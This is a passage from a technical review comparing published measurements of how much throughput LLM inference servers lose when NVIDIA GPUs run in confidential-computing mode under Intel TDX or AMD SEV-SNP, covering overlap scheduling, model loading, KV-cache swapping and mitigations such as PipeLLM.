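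Yang and colleagues found that kernels using unified memory in confidential mode took 189 times as long on average as unprotected kernels with explicit copies, with a range from 1.08 to about 164,000 times. Unified memory accounts for some of this, since it made kernels 5.29 times slower on average without protection. Dividing 189 by 5.29 gives a slowdown of about 36 times from confidential mode.

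A whole program may slow down much less than that figure suggests, because unified memory moves data while the kernel runs, which adds to the measured kernel time, whereas explicit copies happen before the kernel starts and are not counted. Inference servers can mostly avoid the slowdown by copying the weights explicitly and leaving them in GPU memory. But Yang and colleagues found signs that in confidential mode the driver uses the same page-moving mechanism for pinned memory, so a program can be affected even if it doesn't request unified memory.

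### How much depends on the CPU platform?

All four teams that measured launches or encrypted transfers in these tests used Intel TDX. Much less evidence exists for AMD SEV-SNP.

*Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX*, a short 2025 conference paper by Sato, Uranami and colleagues, comes closest to a comparison. It cites earlier measurements of about 22.0 GB/s between an SEV-SNP virtual machine and a GPU, compared with 26.9 GB/s on a server without virtual machines. This 18% loss is far less than the 80% that Yin and Wang found under TDX, but the two figures measure different things. The GPU in the SEV-SNP test had no confidential mode, and the data crossed PCIe unencrypted through pages that the host could read. The result therefore shows how fast transfers can be without encryption over PCIe, and is little guide to their speed with a protected GPU.

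Sato and colleagues tested an older GPU, an RTX A2000, on an Intel server, but they did not measure TDX either. Data moved between the CPU and GPU at 25.8 GB/s both with and without an ordinary virtual machine. GPU passthrough by itself therefore caused no measurable slowdown, and the losses in the other studies must come from the confidential-computing protection.

They do expect TDX to be slower at converting memory pages from private to shared, because the guest has to ask the hypervisor and the TDX module to make the change. They say an SEV-SNP guest can do this alone in a few microseconds. That seems to leave out a step, because the hypervisor must change the page's owner in the reverse map table before a device can write to the page. Either way, a driver that reuses its staging buffers would rarely have to convert a page.

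The closest available figure for encrypted transfers on AMD comes from NVIDIA, which said in 2023 that CPU encryption limited the H100's transfer bandwidth to roughly 4 GB/s. The example server in that announcement has an AMD processor, but NVIDIA does not say which machine it measured. Yang and colleagues reported a similar 3.03 GB/s on Intel. The driver encrypts in software on both platforms, so single-core speed should matter more than the choice between SEV-SNP and TDX.

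Kernel launch times could differ more between TDX and SEV-SNP. In the tests by Misono and colleagues, a simple call to the hypervisor took about three times as long under TDX as under SEV-SNP. If hypervisor calls cause most of the launch delay, as Yang and colleagues argue, SEV-SNP should launch kernels noticeably faster, but if the delay comes from the GPU's firmware or NVIDIA's driver, the two should perform about the same. Running Asad and Grunseid's launch test on an AMD server with the same GPU would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the figure of 12 microseconds per launch applies to TDX and is only a guess for SEV-SNP.

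## How much throughput does a one-GPU inference server lose?

For models that fit in one GPU's memory, most published throughput losses range from under 1% to nearly 40%. The server copies the weights to the GPU once, at start-up, and each decode step then moves only a few kilobytes, so slow bulk copying explains little of the loss. The loss depends more on whether the server can prepare the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. Confidential mode often prevents this, and some inference engines cope with it better than others. The remaining differences come from the model, the load and how each study calculates its figure.

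### Putting the figures on one scale

Throughput loss is the unprotected speed minus the protected speed, divided by the unprotected speed. Some studies divide by the protected speed instead, which gives a larger number, *g*. Others report a slowdown *s*, the unprotected speed divided by the protected speed. These convert as follows:

loss = *g* / (1 + *g*) and loss = 1 − 1/*s*.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured 1,459 tokens per second from Mistral-7B without protection and 1,239 with it, a loss of 15.0%. They report 17.7% because they divide the difference by the protected throughput, which gives the extra capacity an operator would need to make up for the loss.

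| Published figure | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B: gap of 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B: gap of 21.1% | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, vLLM: 1.50 times slower | 33% |
| Verma and Drean, speculative decoding: about 70% more time per token | About 41% |

The measured loss also depends on load. A server that receives fewer requests than it can handle completes them all with or without protection, so its throughput hardly changes. A test must keep the server busy to measure how much capacity the protection takes away. Yin and Wang sent a B300 server only 1.19 requests per second and measured a loss of 1.1%. Other models on the same hardware lost 13 to 28% when the test kept the server busy.

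### Tests on the H100 and H200

The best-known early result is Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They used version 0.5.4 of vLLM, an open-source inference engine like SGLang, and concluded that the loss stays below 7% for most queries:

| Model | H100, one request at a time | H100, many requests | H200, one request at a time | H200, many requests |
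|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3-14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | About 0% | About 0% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Their conclusion that large models lose almost nothing is a poor guide to large models on current software, because their 70-billion-parameter model ran at only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or about 400 milliseconds per token. The 8-billion-parameter model took 7.6 milliseconds per token, and confidential mode added about 0.55 milliseconds. The same delay would add about 0.1% to a 400-millisecond step, which is too little to measure. A faster engine would shorten the step, so the same delay would be a larger share of it.

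Yang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B under vLLM on their H100 server with TDX. They varied the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together, and the sequence length, from 128 to 1,024 tokens. They published speeds relative to another engine, and dividing the protected figures by the unprotected ones gives these losses:

| Batch size | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
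| 1 | 10–12% | 11–14% |
| 8 | 2–5% faster with protection | 9–13% |
| 32 | 6–8% | 4–9% |
| 128 | 0–13% | 4–5% |

The published speeds have only one decimal place, so the losses at large batch sizes could be off by several percentage points. Yang and colleagues do not explain why protection appeared to speed up the 16-bit model at batch size 8. The pattern is clearer in the 4-bit results, where the loss shrinks as the batch grows. A larger batch gives the GPU more work per step, so a fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time. At small batch sizes, compressing the weights shortens each step, so the same delay takes up a larger share. The compressed model was still faster than the 16-bit model at those sizes, with or without protection.

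Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym rented an H100 machine with TDX from Google Cloud. They do not name the inference engine. In one test, requests for Mistral-7B arrived at a fixed 10 per second. In another, a new request started whenever an earlier one finished, and the unprotected server completed about 1.54 per second with 100 in progress. Requests in the fixed-rate test therefore arrived more than six times faster than the server could complete them. That test's token throughput is a fair measure of full capacity, but its waiting times mostly measure the queue. The average wait for a first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it, but this difference is weak evidence of how much confidential mode slows prefill.

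In the second test, throughput losses ranged from about 10 to 17%. Qwen3-30B, the larger model, also reached its limit with fewer requests in progress in confidential mode. It completed 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress and no more than that with 40 or 50. Without confidential mode, it completed 0.97 with 32 in progress and 1.01 with 40. With 32 in progress, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server was already at its limit. With 40 or 50, the waits differed by only 9.7%. An operator who sets the request limit by testing a server without confidential mode could therefore see requests suddenly queue after switching it on.

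#### Tests on AMD

Zhu and colleagues ran their H100 tests on an AMD server with SEV-SNP. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré also used SEV-SNP, testing an H100 on Microsoft Azure with prompts of 256 tokens and replies of 48. On average across batch sizes from 1 to 128, a model with 3 billion parameters handled 22% fewer queries per second with protection on, and one with 32 billion handled 0.3% fewer. They do not say how they calculated these percentages. If they divided the drop by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed, the 22% is a loss of 18%.

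They also report that the overhead rises significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, whereas it falls in Yang and colleagues' 4-bit results. They give no explanation and do not name the engine. The test shows that a small model can lose a lot of throughput on AMD too. Neither AMD study ran the same GPU, model and software under TDX, so the two studies do not show which platform is faster.

### Why the GPU waits for the CPU

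In each decode step, the GPU generates one new token for every request in the batch. The CPU then reads these tokens back, converts them to text and checks whether any reply is finished. It also prepares the next step by admitting new requests and reserving space for them in the KV cache. A simple engine does all this between steps, while the GPU is idle.

Overlap scheduling removes most of that idle time. According to the documentation for Mini-SGLang, a small version of SGLang, the CPU processes the previous batch's results and schedules the next batch while the GPU runs the current one. The GPU does not have to wait for the CPU to read the newest token, because that token is already in GPU memory. In vLLM, this technique is called asynchronous scheduling.

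If the GPU needs time *G* for a step and the CPU needs time *C*, a step takes roughly

max(*G*, *C*) with overlap, and *G* + *C* without it.

When *G* is the larger of the two, overlap hides all of the CPU's work. Any call that makes the CPU wait for the GPU can prevent this. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, writes that its developers had to remove one such leftover wait, along with other obstacles, before overlap worked fully.

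Confidential mode adds a wait at every step, because copying the new tokens back blocks the CPU thread. Verma and Drean explain that the scheduler cannot launch the next step while it is blocked by this copy. The GPU finishes the current step and then sits idle. The tokens are only a few bytes, so the loss comes almost entirely from the timing of the wait.

#### Overlap on and off

Asad and Grunseid saw both extremes with SGLang 0.5.13 on one B200:

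| Model and setting | Requests at once | Off (tokens/s) | On (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, overlap off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

SGLang switches overlap off for Nemotron because part of that model updates a running state that depends on the previous step, so even the unprotected server ran without overlap. Qwen3-8B does use overlap, and with 64 requests its time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds in confidential mode. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. It also produced far fewer tokens, so each token took about 29% more energy. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential mode does not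 increase energy use is therefore true of power draw but not of energy per token.

They attribute the difference between 2% and 39% to "one framework setting". The models also differ, though, and Nemotron's steps take two to four times as long, which makes any fixed delay a smaller share. Yin and Wang ran a cleaner test by changing only the overlap setting and the protection. They served Qwen3.6-27B with vLLM on one B300, with 128 requests at once:

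| | Overlap on (tokens/s) | Overlap off (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode off | 4,522 | 4,153 |
| Confidential mode on | 3,550 | 4,104 |

Protection reduced throughput by 1.2% when both servers ran with overlap off, and by 21% when both ran with it on. The protected server was faster with overlap off than on. Yin and Wang attribute this to overlapped copies queuing for the same secure channel, so the engine does extra work to coordinate them and gets no benefit. On an H200, the protected server ran at nearly the same speed with overlap on or off, and its throughput was 10 to 11% lower than that of an unprotected server with overlap on.

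The confidential server loses 9.2% of its throughput, processing 4,104 tokens per second with overlap off, compared with 4,522 for an unprotected server with overlap on. This is the fair comparison because an operator who did not need protection would leave overlap on. Yin and Wang write that the cost "essentially vanishes" with overlap off, but the 1.2% figure excludes the speed lost by switching overlap off.

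#### A small delay that remains

Without overlap, confidential mode still adds a little time to each step. For Nemotron, the time per output token rose by 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds at all three loads. In Yin and Wang's test with overlap off, it rose by 0.36 milliseconds. The results are close even though the two teams used different engines, models and GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining increase to about 11 microseconds of cipher setup per step, but that is only about a thirtieth of the increase they measured.

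A third of a millisecond adds little to a 22-millisecond step, but it would lengthen Qwen3-8B's 5.48-millisecond step by about 6%. This helps explain why small models on fast GPUs lose the most throughput. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured losses of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Their test of Gemma 4 31B on one B300 fits the same pattern. With unpatched vLLM and eight requests at once, the server lost 22% of its throughput on prompts and replies of 128 tokens each, and 11% on prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 512. Dividing eight by the throughput gives the average time to generate one token for each of the eight requests, including the time spent on prefill. Confidential mode added 4.0 milliseconds to this time in the short test and 3.6 in the long one. The percentage loss was smaller in the long test because the longer prompts made this time about twice as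 long, while the delay hardly changed.

### Do launches explain the loss in vLLM?

Asad and Grunseid also served Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM 0.22 on one B200, using a batch of eight. Each decode step produces eight tokens, so the throughput gives the time per step:

- Confidential mode off: 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms
- Confidential mode on: 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms

The step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, an increase of 50% and a throughput loss of 33%.

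Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to kernel launches. Even with CUDA graphs, vLLM normally records a model in pieces, with a break at every attention layer, so the CPU still has to launch each piece and the work between them. They estimate about 185 launches per step, or about 2.2 milliseconds at 12 microseconds each. They write that their small test program "predicted the serving penalty to the submission".

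That claim is too strong. They obtain the 185 by dividing the measured 2.28 milliseconds by the time per launch. They say this equals the number of pieces but report no separate count. If they inferred the number of pieces from the result, it cannot confirm the result.

The estimated number of launches also depends on the assumed added time per launch. In their larger synthetic test, confidential mode added about 20.5 microseconds per launch, and at that rate 2.28 milliseconds would mean only 111 launches. In eager mode, without CUDA graphs, confidential mode cut the server's throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second. This added about 30 milliseconds per step, which would take about 2,500 launches at 12 microseconds each. They report no launch count for that test either.

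Later in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid also describe the vLLM result as typical of an engine that waits for each token to be copied back, the same problem they found in SGLang. Both causes could contribute, but the calculation with 185 launches leaves no time for the copying wait.

Yin and Wang's tests on a B300 also suggest that launches aren't the main cause. Recording the whole step as one graph should have removed nearly all the launches, yet it made vLLM slightly slower than recording it in pieces. When they profiled the server, they found that 1,138 small copies to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds on average, compared with 32 without confidential mode.

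But those copies may be a symptom of the slowdown. When Yin and Wang combined some of them and reused their memory, the time per token changed by at most one millisecond, out of a gap of nearly nine milliseconds. Turning off overlap was the only setting change that helped much. The most likely explanation is that the CPU thread got stuck in the copy calls while other transfers were using the channel.

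Launches clearly contribute to the throughput loss in eager mode. When an engine uses CUDA graphs, lost overlap explains the evidence better. Counting the launches in a trace of Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, or repeating the test with overlap turned off, would show how much each contributes.

### What reduces the loss

CUDA graphs speed up inference with or without protection. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, they raised the protected server's throughput from 127 to 1,179 tokens per second and reduced the loss from 48% to 33%. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the increase in time per token. In the Nemotron test with 16 requests, using graphs for prefill as well cut the protected server's wait for a first token from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds, but it did not raise output much because the engine already used graphs for decode.

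Graphs do not restore lost overlap, so NVIDIA and others use an asynchronous copy worker, a separate CPU thread that reads back the tokens. The copy still blocks a thread, but it now blocks the worker instead of the scheduler. The scheduler can prepare and launch the next step during the copy, and it waits for the tokens only when it needs them.

Asad and Grunseid tested a version of SGLang that included this worker and two smaller changes. One stops the engine from requesting pinned memory, which has no benefit in confidential mode. The other gives the autotuner a clock that is reliable in confidential mode. The autotuner times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest.

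With these changes, Qwen2.5-72B lost between −0.2% and 0.6% of its throughput with 1 to 32 requests at once. Over ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Asad and Grunseid summarise this as a drop from 35–39% to under 1%. But the two figures come from different models, and the one tested with the patches is nine times as large. Its longer steps would have reduced the percentage loss even without the patches.

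The patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is better evidence for them. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model, but the times are close to those for Qwen3-8B. If it was the same model, the patched server took less than 3% longer per token than the unprotected server, which took 5.48 milliseconds.

Yin and Wang's own worker for vLLM, a patch of about 30 lines, recovered less throughput than the SGLang worker, which removed nearly all of the loss in tests. On a B300, the vLLM worker reduced the loss from 16.5% to 8.3% with 512 simultaneous requests, but the loss was still 15.3% with 128. They had to return the machine before they could repeat the test. On an H200, the same approach raised protected throughput by 6 to 7%.

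Speculative decoding can make the loss worse. The engine guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together, which takes extra exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that on one Blackwell GPU, confidential mode increased time per token by 21–26% without speculative decoding and by about 70% with it. Yin and Wang's highest loss, 59%, was for a model that relied heavily on speculative decoding and served one request at a time. Operators should therefore test whether speculative decoding still saves time in confidential mode.

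#### Are the fixes in released software?

SGLang 0.5.12 did not include all of them. For its own benchmark, NVIDIA had to add one unreleased change to that version and another to FlashInfer, a GPU kernel library that SGLang uses. Asad and Grunseid found the full loss in SGLang 0.5.13 and wrote in June 2026 that the copy worker was not yet standard in released engines. NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.08* describes an August software package with SGLang 0.5.17, but the higher version number does not prove that the worker is included or switched on. Operators can check by looking for the worker in the code they run or by comparing speeds with confidential mode on and off.

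Work on vLLM is less advanced. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, has made what they call preliminary changes, which reduced the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments. Yin and Wang's worker is their own patch, but users of standard vLLM can switch off asynchronous scheduling with one command-line option, which recovered 57% of the lost speed in Yin and Wang's main test. According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, already avoids the blocking wait and some of the slow copies.

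### The studies side by side

| Study | Hardware | Engine | Load | Loss | Authors' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 with SEV-SNP; H200 | vLLM 0.5.4 | 8B to 70B models, single requests and batches | 0–9% | Phala sells confidential inference; the project had grants from io.net and the IOG Foundation |
| Yang and colleagues | H100, TDX | vLLM, version not stated | Llama-3-8B, batches of 1 to 128 | Mostly 4–14% | University researchers |
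| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Not named | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, up to 100 requests | 10–17.5% | Work at a Mozilla subsidiary |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, SEV-SNP | Not named | 3B to 32B models, batches of 1 to 128 | 0.3–22%, formula not stated | University researchers testing their own prototype |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | SGLang 0.5.13, unpatched | 8B and 120B models, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% with overlap, 2–3% without | Sell confidential inference |
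| | | Patched SGLang | 72B model, up to 32 requests | Mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% | |
| | | vLLM 0.22 | 9B model, batch of 8 | 33% | |
| Verma and Drean | B300, TDX | vLLM 0.22 | Gemma 4 31B, 8 requests | 11–22% | Sell confidential inference |
| Yin and Wang | B300, TDX | vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | 21% by default, 9% with overlap off | Phala sells confidential inference |
| | H200, TDX | vLLM 0.22.1 | Qwen3.6-27B | 11% by default, 10% with overlap off | |

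The H100 results mostly agree when put on the same scale, and the 4 to 8% loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured falls within their range. With unpatched software, losses are larger on Blackwell because a faster GPU shortens the step, while the wait for the CPU stays about the same or grows. In Yin and Wang's tests, a set-up that lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300.

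Three companies that sell confidential inference published losses of 20% or more for standard software, even though they would benefit from lower figures. Those figures are easier to trust than the low ones for patched software, which come mainly from one company's tests of its own set-up. Small errors also matter more when the loss is close to zero. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They had to restart the machine between tests to avoid this.

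An operator with one Blackwell GPU and unpatched software should plan for a throughput loss of 10 to 40%, depending mostly on model size and prompt length. With a working copy worker and full use of CUDA graphs, a loss of a few percent is a reasonable target, but no independent group has confirmed it yet.

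## What happens when the model or its cache does not stay in GPU memory?

Confidential mode slows inference far more when a server keeps moving weights or KV cache between CPU and GPU memory. If the model stays in GPU memory, each decode step sends only a few kilobytes over the encrypted path. Loading a model, switching between models, streaming weights from CPU memory and swapping out the KV cache can each send gigabytes. According to NVIDIA, the effect on such a workload depends on whether the encrypted path can supply enough bandwidth to keep the GPU busy.

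### Loading a model

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 GB of weights. At the transfer rates measured in earlier tests, copying them to the GPU takes:

| Transfer rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 3.03 GB/s (encrypted, older server) | 46 s |
| 10 GB/s (encrypted, newer server) | 14 s |
| 51.6 GB/s (unencrypted) | 2.7 s |

At the rates Verma and Drean measured on a confidential B300, the copy would take 9 seconds from ordinary memory and 13 to 35 seconds from pinned memory.

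Real loading takes longer, because the software also has to read and parse the files. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 63 GB of weights in 15 files, into a confidential B300. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, although copying 63 GB at 11 GB/s takes less than six. The slower RTX Pro 6000 took the same time to within half a second, so the GPU was not the bottleneck. Yin and Wang blame the loading software, which handles the files one after another and sends everything through a single CUDA context. They then tried faster loaders, all in confidential mode:

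| Loader | Time on the B300 |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287 s |
| Default with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing fast loader | 36 s |
| Eight CUDA contexts, kept open and reused | 20 s |
| The same, with contexts created before the load and removed after it | 8.4 s |

The contexts copy in parallel but are slow to create and remove. Creating eight took 5.2 seconds and removing them took 3.9 seconds. The 8.4-second figure excludes both times. A version that opened a new context for every file took 254 seconds.

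Yin and Wang call the difference between 287 and 8.4 seconds a "34x model-load slowdown". Both times are for confidential mode but with different loaders, so the ratio measures the gain from better software, not the slowdown from the protection. They do not list a loading time without protection. The fastest loader has room to improve, since it loaded 63 GB in 8.4 seconds, or 7.6 GB/s, while several processes together reached 34 GB/s on the same machine.

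Even a delay of 287 seconds hardly matters for a server that runs one model for weeks, but it does matter to an operator who starts extra servers when traffic rises or must replace a failed one.

### Switching between models

Some operators serve several models from one GPU and load each when requests for it arrive. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. The server held one model at a time and kept a separate request queue for each model. Every reply was 50 tokens long, and each run lasted 20 minutes.

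The server's throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41%. Once a model was loaded into GPU memory, it processed requests equally fast in both modes. The difference came from loading, since unloading took at most 0.01 seconds. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference, and loading took up most of the rest.

The researchers set deadlines of the kind that suit invoice processing better than chat:

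| Deadline | Requests on time, confidential mode off | Requests on time, confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

They also varied how requests arrived, keeping the average rate the same. One pattern had irregular gaps between requests, another alternated bursts with idle periods, and a third had traffic that rose to a peak and fell again. Bursts caused the longest waits and the most missed deadlines, but throughput was similar for all three patterns.

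The scheduler has to decide how many requests to collect before it loads their model. Larger batches mean fewer switches but longer waits. If requests for a model arrive at *r* per second, the deadline is *D* seconds, and loading and processing take *t* seconds, the batch can hold at most

*r* × (*D* − *t*) requests.

With two requests per second and a 40-second deadline, the limit is 60 requests if *t* is 10 seconds and 40 if it is 20. Slower loading therefore forces the scheduler to use smaller batches, and each switch also takes longer. A scheduler that adjusted the batch size in this way met the most deadlines in the tests, but three others, which aimed for each model's most efficient batch size, had clearly higher throughput.

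The three models total 60 GB, so their weights would have fit together in the H100's 80 GB. An operator with these models could keep all three loaded and avoid switching, but would have less room for KV cache. The measured loss is a better guide for models too large to share a GPU, and a faster loader should reduce that loss.

### Streaming weights from CPU memory

An engine can run a model that is too large for GPU memory by keeping some layers in CPU memory and copying them to the GPU when they are needed. Unlike the copying at a cold start, this copying repeats for every decode step.

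*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measures the slowdown with FlexGen, an engine built to run models that don't fit in GPU memory, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The model tested, Meta's OPT-66B, has 132 GB of weights, so at least 52 GB have to cross PCIe for each pass through the model. That takes 0.9 seconds at the 55.3 GB/s measured without encryption and 8.9 seconds at the 5.8 GB/s measured with it.

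FlexGen lost up to 88.2% of its throughput in confidential mode. A program that only waited for transfers would lose about 90% (1 − 5.8/55.3), so encryption accounts for nearly all of the loss.

*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) reports a throughput "overhead" of more than 150% for model offloading, based on tests of vLLM and SGLang on AMD and Intel machines. Throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, so this percentage must be relative to the protected speed. If so, the loss is more than 60% of the unprotected speed.

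### Swapping out the KV cache

Even when a model fits in GPU memory, the GPU can run out of memory when many requests are in progress. An engine can then pause some requests, move their KV cache to CPU memory and bring it back later.

Tan and colleagues tested this with vLLM and OPT-30B, whose weights fill 60 of the H100's 80 GB. They requested several replies to each prompt, which makes the cache larger. At low request rates, confidential mode made little difference because nothing had to move out of GPU memory. Under heavier load, performance fell by 33 to 53%, mostly because the GPU sat idle while the CPU encrypted the cache data returning to it. The smaller OPT-13B left more memory free, and its performance fell by 15 to 24% on one set of conversations and by under 8% on another set with shorter requests. Tan and colleagues describe the 53% as a drop in throughput in one place and an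 increase in latency in another, so it can't be reliably converted to a throughput loss.

Newer models should swap less than OPT-30B, which stores about 1.4 MB of cache per token. That is roughly nine times as much as the 36-layer example model described earlier, because OPT-30B has far more key-value heads.

### Encrypting before the GPU asks

PipeLLM, the program that Tan and colleagues built, reduces these losses by encrypting data before the engine requests it. It runs between the engine and NVIDIA's software, so the engine needs no changes. It works as follows:

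1. PipeLLM identifies swaps by their size. They usually exceed 128 KB, while most other transfers are under 8 KB.
2. It predicts the next block from the pattern so far. FlexGen goes through the layers in the same order each time, and vLLM brings back the most recently paused request first.
3. It encrypts that block on separate CPU threads and keeps the result in private memory. It also write-protects the original, so that it notices if the engine changes the data.
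4. When the engine requests a copy, PipeLLM checks that the prepared block is the right one and still up to date, then moves it to the staging buffer.
5. If the guess was wrong, PipeLLM tries to use the prepared blocks in another order and encrypts again only if it has to.

A wrong guess can invalidate data that PipeLLM has already encrypted, because the message counter in AES-GCM ties each encrypted block to one position in the sequence. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted layers 5, 6 and 7 in advance as messages 10, 11 and 12. If the engine first sends a short list of token numbers, that list becomes message 10, and the GPU can no longer decrypt layer 5. PipeLLM could encrypt layer 5 again as message 11, but then it would also have to re-encrypt layers 6 and 7. Gu and colleagues found that each channel to a copy engine keeps its own counters, so the prediction presumably has to match the channel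 too.

PipeLLM avoids most of this by preparing blocks for slightly later positions than it predicts. If the count is still too low when the engine requests a block, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages until the count reaches the block's position. It can also reorder blocks when the engine has requested several and will wait for all of them. It has to discard a block only if the count has already passed that block's position.

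In one test with vLLM, Tan and colleagues made every prediction of the order wrong, and performance fell by only 8.3%, mainly because of the dummy messages. With normal predictions, PipeLLM recovered most of the lost performance:

| Workload | Drop without PipeLLM | Drop with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, weights streamed | 83–88% | Under 20% |
| vLLM, OPT-30B, cache swapped | 33–53% | 5–14% |
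| vLLM, OPT-13B, cache swapped | Up to 24% | Under 8% |

Much of the remaining drop comes from the transfer, which reached only about 40 GB/s even with the encryption done in advance. That is still about seven times the rate without PipeLLM, so encryption was the main limit on large copies on this machine.

The CPU still has to encrypt the data. Encrypting 40 GB/s at roughly 6 GB/s per core would keep about seven cores busy. Cache swapping needs fewer, and PipeLLM used two threads for it.

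Tan and colleagues reject the simpler remedy of keeping the encrypted weights in CPU memory and sending the same copy each time. They argue that the host could recognise repeated data, and that a GPU that accepted old messages would be open to replay attacks. They suggest that future GPUs could support reuse safely. PipeLLM also leaks a little information, because the host can see the dummy messages and infer when the engine is swapping and how often a prediction fails.

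PipeLLM is a research prototype that intercepts the calls NVIDIA's closed-source library makes to OpenSSL, so a driver update could break it. Its test machine was an ordinary KVM virtual machine, with no mention of TDX, so the results may leave out the overhead of the CPU's protection.

### Moving less cache

Later work mostly tries to send less data or schedule transfers better. Yin and Wang tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a server that had to reload about 1.2 GB of cache for each request. On a B300, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

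Bandwidth alone doesn't explain these times. At the rates they measured, encryption should add about 84 milliseconds to a copy of that size. With the default setting, the increase was 530 milliseconds, which supports their view that the restored cache and the engine's small transfers were delaying each other. But with asynchronous scheduling off, the increase was only 8 milliseconds, so either most of the copying overlapped with other work or less data moved than they state. These are single runs, so the size of the improvement needs confirming.

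They also found that vLLM's offloading saved far more cache to CPU memory than it read back. When they saved only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the amount written fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On a confidential RTX Pro 6000, the wait for the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

An engine can also discard the cache and recompute it from the prompt. At 147,456 bytes per token, as in the 36-layer example, an encrypted path of 10 GB/s restores about 68,000 tokens per second, while an unencrypted path of 51.6 GB/s restores 350,000. If a GPU can process prompts at 100,000 tokens per second, restoring the cache is therefore faster on an ordinary server, but recomputing it is faster on a confidential one. Recomputing takes GPU time away from other requests, so the best choice also depends on how busy the GPU is. Park and Thans found that in confidential mode, requests could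 take up to 50% longer with swapping than with recomputing.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a swap area that needs no encryption of its own. A trusted monitor program keeps the cache in memory that the inference engine cannot read. This protects users from the engine, but confidential mode would still have to encrypt the cache as it crosses PCIe to protect it from the host.

### Which features to avoid

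Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep weights and KV cache on the GPU, and to avoid KV cache offload, weight streaming and CPU expert offload while serving requests. CPU expert offload applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. It keeps some of the experts on the CPU side. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, describe unified memory as a way around the limits of GPU memory, but its slow page faults make it another feature to avoid while serving requests.

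An operator short of GPU memory should first try 4-bit weights, a larger GPU or a lower limit on simultaneous requests. A B200, for example, could hold all of OPT-66B and still have about 50 GB free. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB on a B200, according to Asad and Grunseid. That is enough memory for about 4,700 tokens of cache in the example model, so a cache that only just fits without confidential mode may overflow with it.

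If requests still have to be paused, recomputing their cache is the safer default. Offloading is worth testing for long prompts that many requests share, if the engine saves only blocks it has seen before. Operators should also test chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so other requests can continue between them. Park and Thans found that chunking increases the overhead of confidential mode, because each piece needs another round of encrypted communication.

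## What does it cost to spread a model over several GPUs?

An operator whose model is too large for one GPU can spread it over several instead of streaming weights from CPU memory. The GPUs must then exchange intermediate results for every token, and this traffic also needs protection. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it in hardware, with published throughput losses mostly between 1 and 8%, rising to about 15% when replies are short. On Hopper, the operator must choose between slow encrypted transfers through the CPU and fast links that carry unencrypted data.

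### Four ways to divide a model

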